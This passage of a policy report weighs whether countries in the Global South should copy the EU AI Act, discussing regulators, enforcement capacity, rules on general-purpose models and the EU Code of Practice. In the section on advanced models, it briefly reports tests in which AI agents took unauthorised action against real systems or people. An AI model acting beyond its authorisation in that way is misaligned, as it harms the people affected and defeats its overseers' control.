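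Assessment bodies have a limited role, because the Act lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. Where a certificate is required, as for many medical devices, a small country can accept a European one. A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai recommends that countries recognise each other's testing tools and regulatory sandboxes, and that states with little capacity phase in their rules. Kenya's and Nigeria's bills would instead have a regulator approve AI auditors. Auditors could help, but someone would still have to check them, because their clients would pay them.

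Market surveillance is much harder to replace, because someone must be able to enter a company's office, understand what they find and order a change. Okolo and Raji note that big companies in richer countries can pay AI experts more than local employers can. An authority in Accra has to compete with those salaries too.

The obvious alternative to creating an AI regulator is to use existing ones. IAPP's *When the framework doesn't fit* reports that the Cayman Islands decided against a separate AI regulator because it would make no sense for such a small place. The Caymans are rich, so the argument is stronger for a country that is both small and poor. Larger countries mostly use existing regulators too. Schwab and colleagues studied 144 public bodies that deal with AI and found that about four in five existed before AI became part of their work.

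Existing regulators have powers, staff and a list of the companies they supervise. A central bank can already question a lender about its scoring model, but its rules may not fit the problem. A bank that must report data breaches and suspicious payments may never have to report a model that rejects good borrowers. The central bank also has no authority over recruitment agencies. Recruitment usually has no dedicated supervisor, so a new law would add the most there but would also be hardest to enforce.

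Borrowing countries have courts, and some have a long record of protecting rights against the state, but individual cases are slow. The woman who found a camera in a Kenyan clinic is still waiting for compensation after more than three years.

### Is the AI Act the right thing to copy?

A country that copied the AI Act well would also copy its weaknesses. The EU can legislate only in areas where its member states have given it power, and protecting fundamental rights is not by itself one of those areas. The drafters therefore relied on the EU's power to regulate the single market and adapted its existing method for product safety. A provider has to meet technical requirements before it sells an AI system, much as a manufacturer does with a boiler.

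Some legal scholars warn that this method protects rights only in part. Product safety law can calculate a risk, at least in principle:

risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

Scoring risks by severity works for a boiler that may explode, but it doesn't work well for an insult to someone's dignity, which has no obvious severity score, or for small harms that add up. One rejection by a faulty recruitment tool does an applicant little harm, but the same tool may reject her at 200 companies, and each company's risk assessment will cover only its own vacancies. The AI Act's requirements are also so general that providers largely decide for themselves what they mean. Private standards bodies, where the public has little say, settle some of the remaining details.

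On this argument, spreading the Act would also spread its gaps, a Brussels side effect. Buyers might take a certificate as proof that a system respects people's rights, and companies would neglect whatever the checklist left out. Parliaments might also copy limits that come from the EU's treaties and don't apply to them. Brazil and Kenya, for example, can legislate on rights directly. The scholars who make this argument think parliaments are less likely than companies to spread the gaps, but they expect some countries with few experts to leave the difficult choices to the EU.

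Brazil's bill is the best evidence against the warning about parliaments, although the bill isn't law. Almada describes it as an attempt to strengthen the protection of rights in a framework inspired by the Act. The jurists who drafted it copied the Act's risk levels but added rights such as human review, so a country can copy the Act and still improve on it.

Vietnam's law, which is in force, provides evidence for both answers. Its certificates for systems that classify people by religion don't address whether the state should be doing this at all, which is almost exactly what the scholars fear. But its compensation rule gives victims more than the Act does.

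The warning also needs qualifying, because Europeans can rely on the GDPR and discrimination law where the Act falls short. Nigeria already has a GDPR-style right to contest decisions made solely by a computer, so copying the Act there would leave a smaller gap than in a country without that right.

### Rules for the most advanced models

General-purpose models are a harder problem for most governments than systems with a particular purpose, such as scoring borrowers, because a model's abilities come from its training and pass to every product that companies build on it. Whether a model can make sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning, and almost all the leading developers are in the United States or China. The most capable models can also act on their own in dangerous ways. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, over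 ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules aimed at general-purpose models in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU. They call these "AI middle powers", meaning places that host no developer of the most advanced models but still matter as markets or rule-makers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official sources for four kinds of rule:

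- duties to assess large-scale risks;
- duties to test models or verify claims about them;
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

The study identified 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies. It used the original texts, had outside experts check the results for each country, and recorded the absence of a rule as a finding. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding ones.

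Seven of the 20 are in Latin America, Africa or South Asia:

| Country | Kinds of rule found, out of four | Legal force in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | Some binding: criminal, electoral and court rules |
| India | 4 | One binding provision, on online intermediaries |
| Kenya | 4 | None binding |
| Chile | 3 | A bill only |
| Nigeria | 2 | A bill only |
| Peru | 1 | Binding: a criminal law |
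| South Africa | 0 | None |

Kenya's full score rests on a strategy, a code of practice and the bill that a Senate committee has since recommended shelving, so such coverage can mean little. Brazil has more binding rules than anywhere else in the study except the EU, but its binding duties to assess risks don't apply to the companies that develop models.

Brazil has one rule that comes close to a real safety norm. A 2025 resolution requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and those that don't can face corrective measures. Of the 27 provisions on incident reporting in the study, only three set both a deadline and a consequence, and the other two are EU law. Brazil's rule applies only within the state, though, so a private hospital that uses the same model has no such duty.

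The study found 136 provisions on testing and verification. Of these, 90 let organisations assess themselves and only 30 provide for an independent party. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a pass, just as the lender in Accra never set a limit. Similarly, 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't indicate who would notice a breach.

Hardly any government can make a developer test its model. The study's abstract lists only the EU, but its results also include Article 30 of South Korea's AI act. The two laws also differ in which models they cover. The EU places extra duties on models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider can try to rebut this. South Korea's duties apply only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the model meets two other conditions.

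The study's four categories come partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to do well, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. They examined texts rather than practice, and they left out Vietnam, the clearest case of a country enacting a copy of the Act. Including Vietnam would probably not have changed the findings much, because its government removed the duties on powerful models before the law passed.

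Schwab and colleagues don't regard the weak rules on developers as simply a failure. Most of the provisions outside the EU apply to the organisations that buy or use AI, and a government that can't inspect a laboratory in California may reasonably start by regulating the hospital that uses the laboratory's product. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* goes further, arguing that many of the harms Africans experience come from how institutions use AI, while most international safety work concentrates on the models' capabilities. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that researchers launched a Global South network for trustworthy AI at a summit in India in February 2026 to work on such problems. Such a network can test systems in local conditions but can't order anyone to withdraw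 them.

### Could other countries use the EU's Code of Practice?

Governments in the Global South have little leverage over AI developers, so one proposal is that they use the EU's leverage instead. In July 2025 the EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which turns the Act's duties on model developers into specific measures. These cover transparency, copyright, risk assessment, safety testing, incident reporting and governance, according to OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the Code would be valuable abroad even as many countries moved away from hard regulation. Speakers at the Indian summit also discussed the Code as a possible model for international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*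 (2026).

Schwab and colleagues describe how Iradukunda's 2025 proposal would work. A country would keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could then use its own powers to demand information from the developer, test the model, and order changes or a withdrawal. Kenya could also work through an international network of AI testing institutes that it belongs to.

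This would cost little, and an incident report from Nairobi would have a consequence that Kenyan law can't provide. It would work best when the fault lies in the model itself, because Europeans would face the same danger. If a Kenyan user found that a model gave instructions for making a nerve agent, the AI Office would have a strong reason to act. It would have much less reason to act if a Kenyan lender misused a sound model. The AI Office also has too few staff for its existing work, and Iradukunda accepts that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements.

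Countries might benefit without doing anything if developers followed the Code worldwide, but forecasts conflict on whether they will. Iradukunda expects them to, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model and customising a model for each market would cost too much. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. Both could be right about different measures. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, users in Lagos get that safeguard too, though it may work less well in Hausa than in English. But a start-up there may still not get the documents it needs to assess the product it is building.

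The Code binds only the companies that sign it. Signing doesn't legally prove compliance with the Act, according to Schwab and colleagues, and in 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone. The Code is also weakest for models that anyone can download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it concentrates on documentation and safeguards before release because misuse of such models is hard to monitor afterwards. Developers in poorer countries have good reason to use these models, which are cheap and easy to adapt, so this gap may matter more to them than to Europeans.

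### Can a weak law become stronger?

The best argument for copying the Act anyway is that laws often start weak and can be strengthened later. An existing law gives a rejected borrower something to sue over, a journalist a standard to hold a ministry to, and a regulator grounds to ask for money. Parliament may find it easier to add a missing deadline or penalty than to pass a whole law after a scandal. Data protection offers two precedents. Kenya's authority went from being unknown to ordering compensation in about five years, and Brazil's won concessions from Meta under a law that began without an independent regulator.

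There are already a few cases of weak AI rules gaining force, and Schwab and colleagues report most of them:

- In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies tell people when they are talking to AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves, according to an expert whom the researchers interviewed.
- The Dubai International Financial Centre, which has its own laws, restricted some commercial uses of AI in 2023 without a way of checking compliance. In 2026 it added certification by outside bodies.
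- The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that isn't formally binding. Banks treat it as law because they could lose their licences if they ignored it.
- Japanese companies understand guidance from a ministry as an instruction, partly because the government is also a large customer.

The Chilean case is the most relevant to the Global South, though it rests on one anonymous interview, and a notice is about the cheapest change a company can make. The other cases come from rich places. In the Emirates and Japan, the body that issued the guidance already controlled something the companies wanted, such as a licence or a government contract. The Dubai centre, for example, decides who may do business there. This is a reason to prefer rules from a central bank or health ministry to rules from a new AI authority that has no such power over companies. Nigeria's central bank,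 which has rules on anti-fraud models, is in a good position to repeat the pattern.

Weak laws can stay weak. Argentina's data protection act has changed little since 2000, and Egypt still had no authority to enforce its data protection law two years after passing it. Courts can also weaken a law, as Kenya's High Court did when it set aside the clinic patient's award. If isomorphic mimicry is at work, passing a law may reduce the pressure for change, because the government can point to the law when people complain.

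Some of the documents a copied AI Act requires could help people later, even if no regulator reads them at the time. In the Kenyan clinic case, the recorder had overwritten the hour in question by the time the police seized it. If lenders had to keep their models' logs for six months, as the EU will require, evidence would be less likely to be lost that way, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask a court for the logs. A public register of high-risk systems, like the one in Kenya's bill, would help journalists more than a technical file in a company's archive, because a reporter in Nairobi could at least see which hospitals and lenders to ask.
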